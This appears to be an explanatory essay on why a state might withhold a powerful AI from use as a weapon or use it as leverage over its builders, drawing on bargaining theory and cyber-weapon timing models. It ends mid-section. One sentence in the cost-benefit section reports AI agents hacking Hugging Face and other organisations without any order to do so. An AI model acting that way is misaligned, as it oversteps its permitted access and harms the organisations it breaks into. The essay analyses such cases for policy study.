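# Why a state might withhold a powerful AI from use as a weapon, or use it as leverage over its builders

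## What are a state's options once it controls a powerful AI?

A state that controls a highly capable AI can weaponise it, meaning use it to attack, or directly help attack, an opponent's forces, networks, economy or people. It can withhold the AI from that use, secretly or openly. It can also use its control as leverage over the AI's builders, meaning the company, laboratory and staff who made the system and know how to maintain and improve it. Researchers in international relations and AI governance study these choices. International relations scholars have worked since the 1950s on why states keep weapons they do not fire. AI governance is a much younger field and draws heavily on their work.

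Builders matter more for AI than they did for most earlier weapons, because private companies make the leading systems. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, describe advanced AI systems as having gone from commercial software to national assets.

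Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic previewed in April 2026, would be equally useful to defenders and attackers because both look for security flaws in software. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), it is so good at finding these flaws that Anthropic restricted it to a vetted group of institutions, which were to repair the flaws before anyone exploited them.

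### One flaw, five options

Suppose a state controls an AI of this kind, and the AI finds an unknown flaw in the software that runs a rival's railways.

1. The state can use it as a weapon: break in and stop the trains. The rival's engineers will then hunt for the way in, and once they close it the flaw is worthless.
2. It can withhold secretly. It files the flaw away and says nothing, which gives it a clandestine capability, one that works only (or works best) while the opponent does not know of it. If its own railways run the same software, they stay exposed too.
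3. It can withhold openly, by letting the rival know that it has such an AI and is not attacking with it. It might go further and report the flaw to the software's maker, much as Anthropic's vetted institutions were meant to do.
4. It can trade restraint for something. It leaves the railways alone if the rival leaves its power grid alone, say, or if both sides admit inspectors.
5. It can turn to the builders and tell the company who may use the model, and on what terms. The company complies because the state controls something it needs, such as permission to sell. No foreign rival need come into it.

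A state can do several of these at once. It might keep one flaw secret, repair another and bargain over a third, while pressing the company for a better model.

### What "control" can mean

The word covers at least four different positions, and they differ in who gets to decide.

A state has the fullest control over an AI when it holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training that constitute the model. With the weights and enough computers, the state can decide whether to use the AI and run it without asking anyone. It may still need the builders to keep the system current.

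Buying access gives a state less control, since the model stays on machines that someone else runs and the seller chooses which version to sell. The European Union's cybersecurity agency spent months negotiating the type and scope of its access to Mythos. Bloomberg reports that it got Mythos 5 in September 2026 but not the newer Mythos 5.1. The seller's own government can also interfere. In June, during the Pentagon's supply-chain dispute with Anthropic, parts of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

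Even where a state doesn't hold a model's weights, its legal power over the company can reach further than a contract. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive covering Mythos 5 and a sister model, Fable 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the models, including, by Anthropic's account, the company's own foreign employees, but did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for every user, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The company objected that the same standard, applied across the industry, would essentially halt all new deployments, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order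 limiting foreign access*. This kind of power lets a government block the use of a model, but to put the model to work for the state, the government still needs the company's cooperation or some further power to force it.

A state can also choose softer arrangements in between. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the US government voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither side has to say whether a company took part. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has a key role in the programme and wants access to "all" models.

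A state can also get a powerful AI by stealing it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with human-level performance across a wide variety of tasks) if China builds it first. No supplier can control how a state uses a stolen working copy, but the state gets no updates and no help from the people who understand the system. After a theft, the original owner can no longer keep the capability out of use by holding back its own copy.

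A state is made up of many offices, and one office's decision to withhold an AI binds the others only if somebody enforces it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the American cyberdefence agency CISA obtained full access to Mythos Preview in June 2026, while it still lacked clear guidance from the White House. Within two weeks, another part of the same government was losing access to Mythos 5.

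### Withholding is a matter of degree

It is harder to tell whether a state is withholding a general-purpose AI from use as a weapon than whether it is withholding a warhead, because the model that drafts a ministry's letters can also plan a military campaign. Pruet and colleagues observe that the boundary between specialised military AI and general models is blurring, and they cite the marine chronometer as a precedent. Its makers wanted to improve commercial navigation, but it let ships fix their longitude precisely, which soon brought more countries within reach of European navies. More recently, The National's *Quest for 'magic AI kill switch'* (2026) describes a Yemen-based weapons cell that used Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, to develop guidance software for a rocket.

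Military uses of a powerful AI range from planning and intelligence analysis, through cyber operations and target selection, to attacks without a human decision. A single commercial model family has apparently been used for all of these. *Anthropic's 154-Page Warning Is the Best Argument Yet for Beating China*, from Amuse on X, summarises a report Anthropic published in September 2026. Amuse on X is a pseudonymous opinion newsletter, so its account warrants caution. It says that a China-based operation used Claude to compile dossiers on religious leaders, and that Chinese operators used it to spy on roughly 50 organisations. It also says that an Iran-linked user assembled targeting recommendations against US naval forces, and that developers in Russia wrote software for drone swarms that pick a target and detonate on their own.

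A government that promises to withhold its AI may therefore be ruling out only the far end of that range. An AI summary of a rival's harvest is ordinary intelligence work, while a summary that ranks the rival's bridges by how badly their loss would hurt directly helps an attack. The same machine could produce both in one afternoon, and an outside observer would have great trouble telling the two tasks apart.

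### Threats and bargains

A state might hold back a weapon that works because the threat of using it can be enough to get what the state wants. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes taking something by force from making someone hand it over. The second requires only that the person expects to be hurt if he refuses, so the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve".

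In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling divides threats into deterrence and compellence. Deterrence aims to prevent an act by threatening consequences if it happens, while compellence aims to make an opponent do something or stop something already under way. He gives the example of a car parked across a road. The parked driver deters an oncoming driver by staying there, because the oncoming driver must decide whether to collide. To compel the parked driver to move, the oncoming driver has to go so fast that he cannot stop and only the parked driver can prevent the crash, which is harder to arrange and much more dangerous.

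With the railway flaw, "attack our grid and your trains stop" is deterrence, and "withdraw your troops by Friday or your trains stop" is compellence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but compellence needs a deadline that gives the opponent time to comply without letting him put it off. Deterrence leaves the first move to the opponent, whereas compellence usually means starting the punishment and continuing until he gives way, so the state making the threat must be able to bear the punishment too. Both kinds of threat also need an assurance, because "one more step and I shoot" works only on someone who believes he won't be shot if he stops.

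A state can compel the other side more quietly by cutting off its supplies. In June 1945, French troops held part of northern Italy against Allied wishes. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, which they did. Withdrawing access to a model similarly does little on the first day, but the pressure grows for as long as the other side holds out.

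The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why threats and bargains between rational leaders ever fail, given that war costs both sides something. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* imagines a country, Strongland, with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10, Strongland can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, and Weakville 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Any peaceful split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would. In general, if Strongland wins with probability *p* and the costs, as fractions of the prize, are *a* for Strongland and *b* for Weakville, the same is true of any split that gives Strongland a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Such a range exists whenever war costs anything.

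One of Fearon's two main answers is that states have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. The seller of a used car knows its faults and gains by hiding them, so the buyer discounts what the seller says. Suppose Strongland's 80% chance of winning depends on a secret AI, and Weakville believes the odds are even. Weakville then expects 40 from a war and won't accept less, but Strongland won't leave it more than 30, so they can't agree on a split. Strongland could announce the AI, but a bluffer would announce one too, and real proof might show Weakville which flaws to repair.

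Fearon's other explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a promise is not believable because the promiser will later gain by breaking it. A flatmate who offers to pay his share of the rent after he has moved out has this problem, and so does a state whose AI is improving fast. The state can promise to respect today's settlement next year, but nobody will be able to enforce the promise, so its neighbour may prefer a preventive attack, made now to stop the state from becoming stronger. Fearon also considers a third cause, disputes over things that can't be divided, but finds it less compelling. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are commitment problems too.

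Fearon's argument treats each state as one rational decision-maker, but he concedes that leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer its harms are very important in practice. That concession seems relevant here, given the events at CISA and the National Security Agency.

States try to get round both problems with costly signals, which convey a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to imitate them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes tying hands, which creates a penalty at home for backing down later, from sinking costs, such as paying to mobilise troops now. A survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament provides some direct evidence that politicians read such signals roughly as the theory predicts. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both types of signal changed the members' judgements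 of an opponent's resolve, though by amounts that varied with each leader's outlook on foreign policy.

### Could the AI settle the matter outright?

All of this bargaining depends on the other side still being able to retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position, would take that ability away.

Experts disagree about whether AI can give one state military mastery over the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their views into three camps. The first, which it calls the dominance doctrine, expects AI to take over AI research itself, so that a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. It expects the leader to use that lead to build weapons that cheaply neutralise every rival's defences. The second camp expects similar progress but thinks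 humanity will lose control of the resulting AI, in which case no state wins. The third expects AI to replace much human work without giving any one actor military mastery over the rest.

CNAS assumes for the sake of argument that AGI arrives, but denies that dominance would follow automatically. A state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power by applying it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this might sometimes prove unworkable. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, likewise emphasizes whether armed forces can absorb the technology at all.

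A state's options depend largely on whether AI capability rises smoothly with resources or jumps. Pruet and colleagues describe one way it could jump. Some operations contain traps, which are moves that look good unless you plan far enough ahead. If only one side's AI can plan that far, it can set traps the other side can't avoid, so a modest difference in computing power becomes a large difference in outcomes. They also allow for "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in narrow areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. The flaw-finder is an example of spiky AI, and it could hurt a rival badly without giving the state anything close to mastery over all its rivals. Nobody has measurements that settle whether capability rises smoothly or jumps, and CNAS calls its own analysis informed speculation.

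### The basic comparison

Short of a decisive advantage, the choice to weaponise comes down to a rough inequality. Use is attractive only if

*G* > *V* + *R* + *E*

where *G* is the gain from using the AI now and *V* is the value of keeping the option, including whatever the state could get by threatening with it, trading it away or saving it for a worse day. *R* is the expected retaliation, the chance of it multiplied by the damage. *E* is the expected loss from error, worked out the same way. Nobody should set *E* at zero: Bloomberg notes that OpenAI's agents hacked the research platform Hugging Face and that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, all without any government ordering an attack.

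Some invented numbers for the railway flaw show how the terms interact. Stopping the trains is worth 50 to the state, and keeping the flaw is worth 30. There is a 40% chance of retaliation that would do 40 in harm, an expected loss of 16, and a 10% chance that the attack spreads out of control and does 100 in harm, an expected loss of 10. The value of keeping the flaw and the two expected losses add up to 56, which is more than 50, so the state holds back. Then it learns that the rival will replace its railway software next month. The value of keeping the flaw drops to 5 and the total falls to 31, so attacking becomes the better choice, even though stopping the trains is still worth 50.

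## When is a secret capability worth more unused?

The value of keeping a secret capability unused depends mainly on how long it will stay secret and how badly the state may need it later. It also depends on what the state could gain by revealing it.

### Showing it to a rival

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe a trade-off between political gain and military effectiveness. A state can threaten a rival only with a weapon the rival knows about, but a rival that knows about it can take countermeasures. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast capabilities that depend on secrecy with ordinary arms. A new tank still works after the enemy has heard of it, but a technique for disabling missiles through a flaw in their systems may stop working altogether, because the enemy can repair the flaw.

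Most earlier scholars concluded that states have little reason to reveal such things. Green and Long think this is too strong for long peacetime competitions, in which a state also wants to impress its allies and discourage its rival. They expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability under two conditions:

1. The capability can be duplicated. This means duplicated by its owner, not copied by the rival: if the state has another way to do the same job, it loses little when the rival blocks this one.
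2. The rival's ability to respond is in doubt. The countermeasure may cost too much, or the organisation that would have to adopt it may be too slow.

Two American cases from the early 1980s show why a state might conceal one capability and reveal another. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily if they had known about them, and Washington told them nothing. In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to their radio traffic, because the intercepts showed that Moscow's account was a lie. This disclosure put less at risk because the Americans had other ways to listen, changing the procedures would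 have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence force was likely to resist an overhaul.

The main historical test is the American tracking of Soviet nuclear missile submarines. During the 1960s the United States tracked them very successfully, and kept quiet about it for fear that the Soviets would make them harder to hear. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did just that, and the United States took years to recover some of the lost ability. By the 1980s American policy was much less discreet. According to Ford and Rosenberg's *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan’s Maritime Strategy*, the navy's strategy explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis, and the navy exercised aggressively in nearby seas.

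*Conceal or Reveal?* treats the submarine history as confirming its predictions. The history fits, but it is one long case, and the spy ring makes the later part harder to interpret. Once the Soviets knew about the tracking, the Americans had less of a secret to protect, and they might have turned to open pressure regardless of what the two conditions implied.

A state can sometimes ease the trade-off by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets see that its stealth aircraft were a threat, while apparently feeding them false technical details. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* studies how a government can choose what to reveal, when and to whom, and its cases include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft. In a shorter article in War on the Rocks,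 Mahnken counts both as successes and argues that such disclosures can lead a rival to waste money on the wrong weapons.

This is probably harder with software. The state in the railway example could stop one empty freight train at an hour it had announced. The rival would learn that the threat was real, but its engineers would also have logs to study.

### What secrecy costs its owner

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, adds a military objection to concealment. Crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions will use it badly, and the weapon may not work at all. Secrecy also keeps a state's own commanders from including the weapon in their plans. Green and Long report that even in classified American war games, many players lack clearance for the relevant programmes. They must trust that some unexplained capability exists and will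 work, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust".

Lack of practice may be less of a problem for an AI than for a missile, because the AI's operators can rehearse against a copy of the target's software. But they need an accurate copy, and the people planning the wider campaign need to know that the AI exists.

Revealing a capability can also spread the technology to others. In *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), published in the same journal, Allison and Herzog responded to Green and Long, and the two pairs debated the risks of this diffusion. Unlike a countermeasure, which cancels the weapon, diffusion gives the same weapon to someone else, possibly a third country that the state never meant to impress. A capability can satisfy both of Green and Long's conditions and still spread. For AI, the demonstration alone may help imitators, because it shows every other laboratory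 that the capability is possible and worth paying for.

### Revealing in the middle of a crisis

Green and Long write about long peacetime rivalries. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. In its formal model, an aggressor and a defender are each unsure of the other's strength, and revealing the weapon is rational in three situations.

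- A much stronger state can reveal a weapon instead of making a riskier show of force, if its rival has underestimated it.
- Between equals, a state can reveal a weapon to sober up a rival whose leaders are gambling, perhaps because of trouble at home.
- A state whose forces have done badly elsewhere can reveal a weapon to repair its reputation. Jensen and his co-authors expect Russia to do this after its losses in Ukraine.

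All three situations depend on the rival noticing the weapon and drawing the intended conclusion, so the state needs good intelligence about who in the rival's government will interpret the signal. The study's cases are mostly hypothetical crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea. The researchers chose a formal model partly because states hide or exaggerate their strength, which leaves the historical record uneven. The three situations are therefore deduced from bargaining theory, and the study offers little evidence that governments behave this way.

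Strongland and Weakville couldn't agree on a split while Strongland's AI was secret. If Strongland proves that the AI exists, Weakville will settle for as little as 10. But if the proof also shows Weakville which flaws to repair, and the odds really do become even, what Strongland can expect from a war falls from 70 to 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. Strongland therefore has to get an agreement signed and make it binding before Weakville finishes the repairs. A state can expect to manage that against a slow bureaucracy, which is Green and Long's second condition, but probably not against a rival that can patch its software in a week.

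### When to use it

A state that keeps its capability secret may still want to know when to attack. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleague Rumen Iliev modeled this choice for cyber weapons in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). They compare it to handling a double agent. The agent may be worth saving for an important deception, but if his handlers wait too long, the enemy may find him out.

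Time in the model passes in periods, say years. Each year the stakes take some value, and the state sees this year's stakes before it decides. It knows how often high stakes come up but not when they will. Three numbers describe the rest:

- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the weapon still works next year if the state uses it now.
- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it still works next year if the state doesn't use it.
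- The discount factor, *w*, is the value today of a gain of 1 next year.

The state picks a threshold and uses the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. Let *p* be the chance that they do so in a given year, and *m* the average stakes in those years. When the state uses the weapon it gains *m* on average and keeps a weapon worth *V* with probability *S*. When it waits it gains nothing and keeps the weapon with probability *P*. So

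*V* = *p*(*m* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *pm* / (1 − *pwS* − (1 − *p*)*wP*)

In this example, the stakes follow the roll of a die, with *w* = 0.9 and *S* = 0.3. The table gives the weapon's value for each threshold at four levels of persistence.

| Use it when the stakes reach | *P* = 0.3 | *P* = 0.6 | *P* = 0.8 | *P* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at once) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
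| 2 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

With *P* = 0.95, a state that uses the weapon at once can expect to gain 4.8, and one that waits for a roll of 4 or more can expect 5.7. With *P* = 0.3, the weapon is no more likely to survive unused than used, so the state should use it immediately, even on a roll of 1. In this example, waiting is better only when *P* is above about 0.53.

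A short rule lies behind the table. Using the weapon at stakes *s* brings *s* + *wSV*, and waiting brings *wPV*, so the state should use it when

*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

For *P* = 0.95 the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.65 × 5.7, or about 3.3, so a 3 is too low and a 4 is enough. This is the value of keeping the option, labelled *V* in the earlier comparison of gains and losses, and it depends on the gap between persistence and stealth. A weapon that survives its own use is worth a great deal, but the state gains little by saving it. With *P* fixed at 0.8, Axelrod and Iliev show that raising *S* from 0.1 to 0.8 nearly triples the weapon's value, from 4.29 to 12.50, while lowering the best threshold from 3 to 1.

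Waiting makes more sense when very high stakes are possible but rare. If the six faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the state with *P* = 0.95 should wait for a 16 or a 32. That policy is worth about 23.5, compared with 14.4 for using the weapon at once. International politics looks more like this second die than the first, which is a reason not to judge a rival's arsenal by what the rival does in years when little is at stake.

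### How well the model fits real cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, and fixing any one of them could have stopped it from working, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers made it stealthy, and it escaped detection for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favor early use, which is apparently what happened.

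"Timing of Cyber Conflict" argues that China got the timing wrong in a 2010 dispute that involved no computers. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China, which supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. Then Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. China's hold on the market could have lasted for years if it had not used it in a fishing dispute.

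The American decision not to open the 2011 Libya campaign with a cyberattack is consistent with the model, in which a state saves such a weapon for higher stakes, but officials also had other reasons. Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker reported in *The New York Times* that October that the Obama administration had debated disabling Libya's air defences by computer and decided against it. One official compared such capabilities to a Ferrari that its owner keeps in the garage for the big race. Aircraft and cruise missiles could destroy the radars anyway, so the stakes were only whatever the cyber weapon would have added. Officials worried about setting a precedent for Russia and China, doubted that they could prepare the attack in time, and disagreed about whether the president had to inform Congress. We can't tell from this case how much the value of saving the weapon affected the decision.

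A state also has to weigh the precedent that using the capability would set. Axelrod and Iliev argue that Stuxnet's designers probably gave too little weight to the damage its discovery would do to the norm against industrial sabotage. Their model also covers only the attacker's side. It assumes the target's vigilance is fixed and leaves out the possibility that the target is a rival with cyber weapons and a timetable of its own.

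### One flaw, or a machine that finds them

An AI affects persistence in several ways, most of which reduce it. Before AI was used to find flaws, a secret flaw could last a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in Chrome and Firefox, which puts *P* close to 1. They also predicted that if people put more effort into the search, others would find each flaw sooner, persistence would fall, and owners would use their weapons earlier and for smaller stakes. They had a growing market for flaws in mind, but an AI that searches software easily has the same effect, especially when its maker gives it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

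Rivals also catch up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, a May 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson, gives a rough idea of how quickly. Open models are those whose weights anyone can download. If an AI found the railway flaw today, a freely available one might be able to find it by early next year. The figure is only a guide, because it compares published models and a state might have a better one in secret. A rival would also need enough computers to run its AI, and would have to think of pointing it at the right software. The decision depends on how the lead compares with the gap between crises. A four-month lead leaves plenty of time to wait if high-stakes crises come every few weeks, but is almost useless if they come once in ten years.

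A flaw can remain unrepaired after it is found, though. One study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found about 30% of disclosed flaws still unpatched after a month. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) argues that attackers exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure faster than defenders can deal with them, and that AI is speeding this up. If a railway can't stop its trains to update the signalling, a flaw in that system may keep its high persistence even after everyone has learned of it.

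An AI that can find new flaws remains useful after any one of them is fixed, so the state has to work out *S* and *P* separately for the flaw and for the AI. Because the state can replace a single flaw, that flaw satisfies Green and Long's first condition, and the state could reveal it to prove what its AI can do. The AI might have a persistence of 0.95 as long as rivals stay behind. Whether to save it depends on what happens after an attack.

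If the rival repairs only the flaw that was used, the AI can still find others, and its stealth is nearly as high as its persistence. With *S* = 0.9 in the die example, the best policy is to attack whatever the stakes. The state loses almost nothing by using the AI, and only the fear of retaliation or error gives it a reason to hold back. This seems most likely where the target runs a lot of old software and repairs it slowly. This case also fits spying better than sabotage, since the victim of sabotage looks for the cause.

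The attack may instead frighten the rival into searching all its systems with an AI of its own. The finder's stealth then drops towards 0.3 while its persistence stays at 0.95, so the state should save it for something big. China's hold on rare earths was similar, in that everyone could see the dependence but paid to end it only after China had used that hold. Waiting makes sense only while the state's lead is likely to outlast the wait. If rivals are four months behind and no crisis is in sight, the finder's persistence falls too, and the state has to choose between using it soon and getting some other benefit from it, such as repairing the state's own software.

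AI also changes what an attack can achieve. Cyber weapons have mostly had limited, tactical effects. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, traces this to three obstacles: attackers couldn't predict the results with confidence, had to work through complex classification rules, and had too few experts to run sophisticated operations at scale. He expects AI to ease these obstacles, though not equally, and to significantly expand the strategic potential of cyber operations. In the model, this raises the stakes the weapon can serve, which favours using it if the attack is valuable now and waiting if the larger effects would matter mainly in a war.

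### Theft

In the model, a secret that fails is worth nothing afterwards. The loss of EternalBlue did far more harm than that. The US National Security Agency built this tool around a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for years without telling Microsoft. After learning that someone had taken it, the agency warned the company, which issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Many organisations had not installed the fix, and in May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain. In June the NotPetya attack also used it and did billions of dollars of damage.

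EternalBlue was an excellent weapon by the measures of stealth and persistence, since it survived years of use. Those measures leave out the harm a thief could do with it. If there is a 5% chance each year of a theft that does the state 100 units of harm, holding the weapon carries an expected loss of 5 units a year, nearly the whole value of the best weapon in the table. The state bears that risk for as long as its own hospitals and railways run the flawed software.

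Someone who steals the weights of a flaw-finding AI gets much more than someone who steals an exploit like EternalBlue, because the copy can keep finding flaws that the AI's original owner has never seen. Microsoft could patch the Windows flaw that EternalBlue used, but nobody can recall a copied set of weights.

Secrecy does protect an AI from distillation, in which an imitator trains its own model on the answers of a better one. If only a few officials can query the AI, outsiders have no answers to train on. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, alleges that China distils American models and also steals the technology directly. He writes for an advocacy group that wants Congress to act, so his claim of a coordinated campaign is one side's case. Stealing the weights takes only one careless or disloyal person with access to them. A state that allows few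 users in order to prevent this runs into Holmes's problem, because hardly anyone will have practised with the AI when a crisis comes.

A state can reduce the danger to its own systems by reporting flaws to the software's maker. This was a painful choice for an agency that had only a few useful flaws. A state whose AI finds hundreds can report most of them and still keep secret the ones in software that its rival uses and it does not.

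## Can a state gain from an AI weapon it never uses?

A state can gain from an AI weapon it never uses if a rival will give something up to stop the weapon from being used. The rival may drop a plan or grant a demand because it fears an attack, or it may hold back a weapon of its own in exchange. Both outcomes depend on what the rival believes about the AI, which it can't inspect.

### What a threat needs

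A threat works only if the opponent believes that the capability exists, that refusing the demand will bring an attack, and that giving in will prevent one.

Suppose the state with the railway flaw demands that its rival withdraw its troops. Giving in would cost the rival *D*, and stopped trains would cost it *H*. The rival thinks there is a chance *q* of an attack if it refuses, and a chance *r* of an attack even if it gives in. Refusing therefore costs *qH* on average and giving in costs *D* + *rH*, so the rival gives in only if

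*D* < (*q* − *r*)*H*

A rival that has never heard of the AI, or doubts that it works, puts *H* near zero. A rival that thinks the state is bluffing puts *q* near zero. The chance *r* is easier to overlook but matters just as much, and the state can keep it low by letting the rival see that it holds back. With *H* at 50, *q* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.1, the rival will pay up to 35 to avoid the attack. If the state has been using its AI to stop ports and banks whenever that was convenient, the rival may raise its estimate of *r* to 0.6, and then it will pay only 10. The threat has lost more than two thirds of its value, even though the AI is as good as before and the state is just as determined.

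In 1962 President Kennedy got Soviet missiles out of Cuba partly by promising not to invade the island afterwards. But steps that make a threat more believable can make such a promise less believable, a problem the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Karl Mueller mentions an extreme example, automating the retaliation with no human in the loop, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An AI with orders to stop the trains on Friday unless the troops have left would push *q* close to 1. But the rival would also have to trust the AI to recognise a withdrawal and then do nothing.

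### Why rivals doubt claims about AI

A state can photograph a rival's missile silos from space, but a photograph of a data centre shows very little about the AI inside. The owner could prove how strong the AI is by revealing a flaw it has found, but the rival might then repair the flaw.

Test scores are weak evidence of military effect. A model that finds security flaws in a laboratory may still be unable to get into a working railway, stay there unnoticed and stop the trains on a chosen day while engineers try to restart them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, recount a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had Anthropic's Claude Code carry out 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. Newer models would probably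 do better, but the case is still better evidence than a benchmark of how models perform against real targets. The campaign also aimed at theft, which is usually easier than sabotage on demand.

Claims about AI are also easy to make. A government gains by exaggerating what it has, and Mueller points out that companies have strong incentives to oversell AI to attract investment. A rival that has heard several announcements of world-changing models will reasonably discount the next one, even if it is true.

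*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how governments and companies can make such messages more believable. It adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's tied hands and sunk costs. The sender incurs instalment costs repeatedly, for example by admitting inspectors every year. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them through its later conduct. A developer's investment in interpretable models might be an example, since it is expensive now and may lead to a better product later. Most signals of this sort show good intentions, so they help with *r* more than with *H* or *q*. The study also notes that AI companies may not want the same things as their governments. A rival that sees an American company restrict a model then has to guess whether Washington intended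 it as a signal.

### Ways to demonstrate an AI

A state could let outsiders test its AI on a copy of the rival's railway software and publish only the result. The rival would learn roughly how good the AI is without seeing any particular flaw in the software. But the rival would have to trust the testers, who would see a good deal of the AI at work. The test would also leave out the night staff, who might notice that something was wrong on the real railway.

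A cryptographic fingerprint reveals less. The state writes a description of the flaw, runs it through a function that turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the flaw. If the state later publishes the description, anyone can check that it produces the same string, so the state must have known about the flaw when it published the string. Until then the string proves nothing, because a state that had found no flaw could publish one that looks just like it.

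A limited operation shows what the AI can do more convincingly than any test, because it succeeds against real defenders. But it also gives the rival evidence to study, and it makes the state's promise of restraint less credible, because the state has attacked before the rival refused any demand.

A state can avoid some of that damage by planting access in a rival's systems and leaving it unused. Dustin Volz reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in April 2025 that, at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had linked intrusions into American ports, water utilities and other infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation took them as an admission and a warning. American officials had already found many of the intrusions, so China revealed little by hinting at them. This suggests that a capability can become useful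 for threats once it is no longer secret.

The state could also disclose flaws in the rival's own systems. Anthropic did something similar without meaning to threaten anyone. Dodge and Hochberg note that in April 2026 the company disclosed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The makers of the software could check those findings. If a state gave its rival 50 flaws in the rival's power-grid software, the rival would know that the AI was good and would wonder how many other flaws it had found. The state could no longer count on using those 50 flaws, but its AI could probably find others, and the state might even look helpful. However, the disclosure would not show that the state could use any of the flaws to cause a blackout.

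### Do stronger weapons win concessions?

Even a weapon that everyone believes in may not win much. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, whose power nobody doubts.

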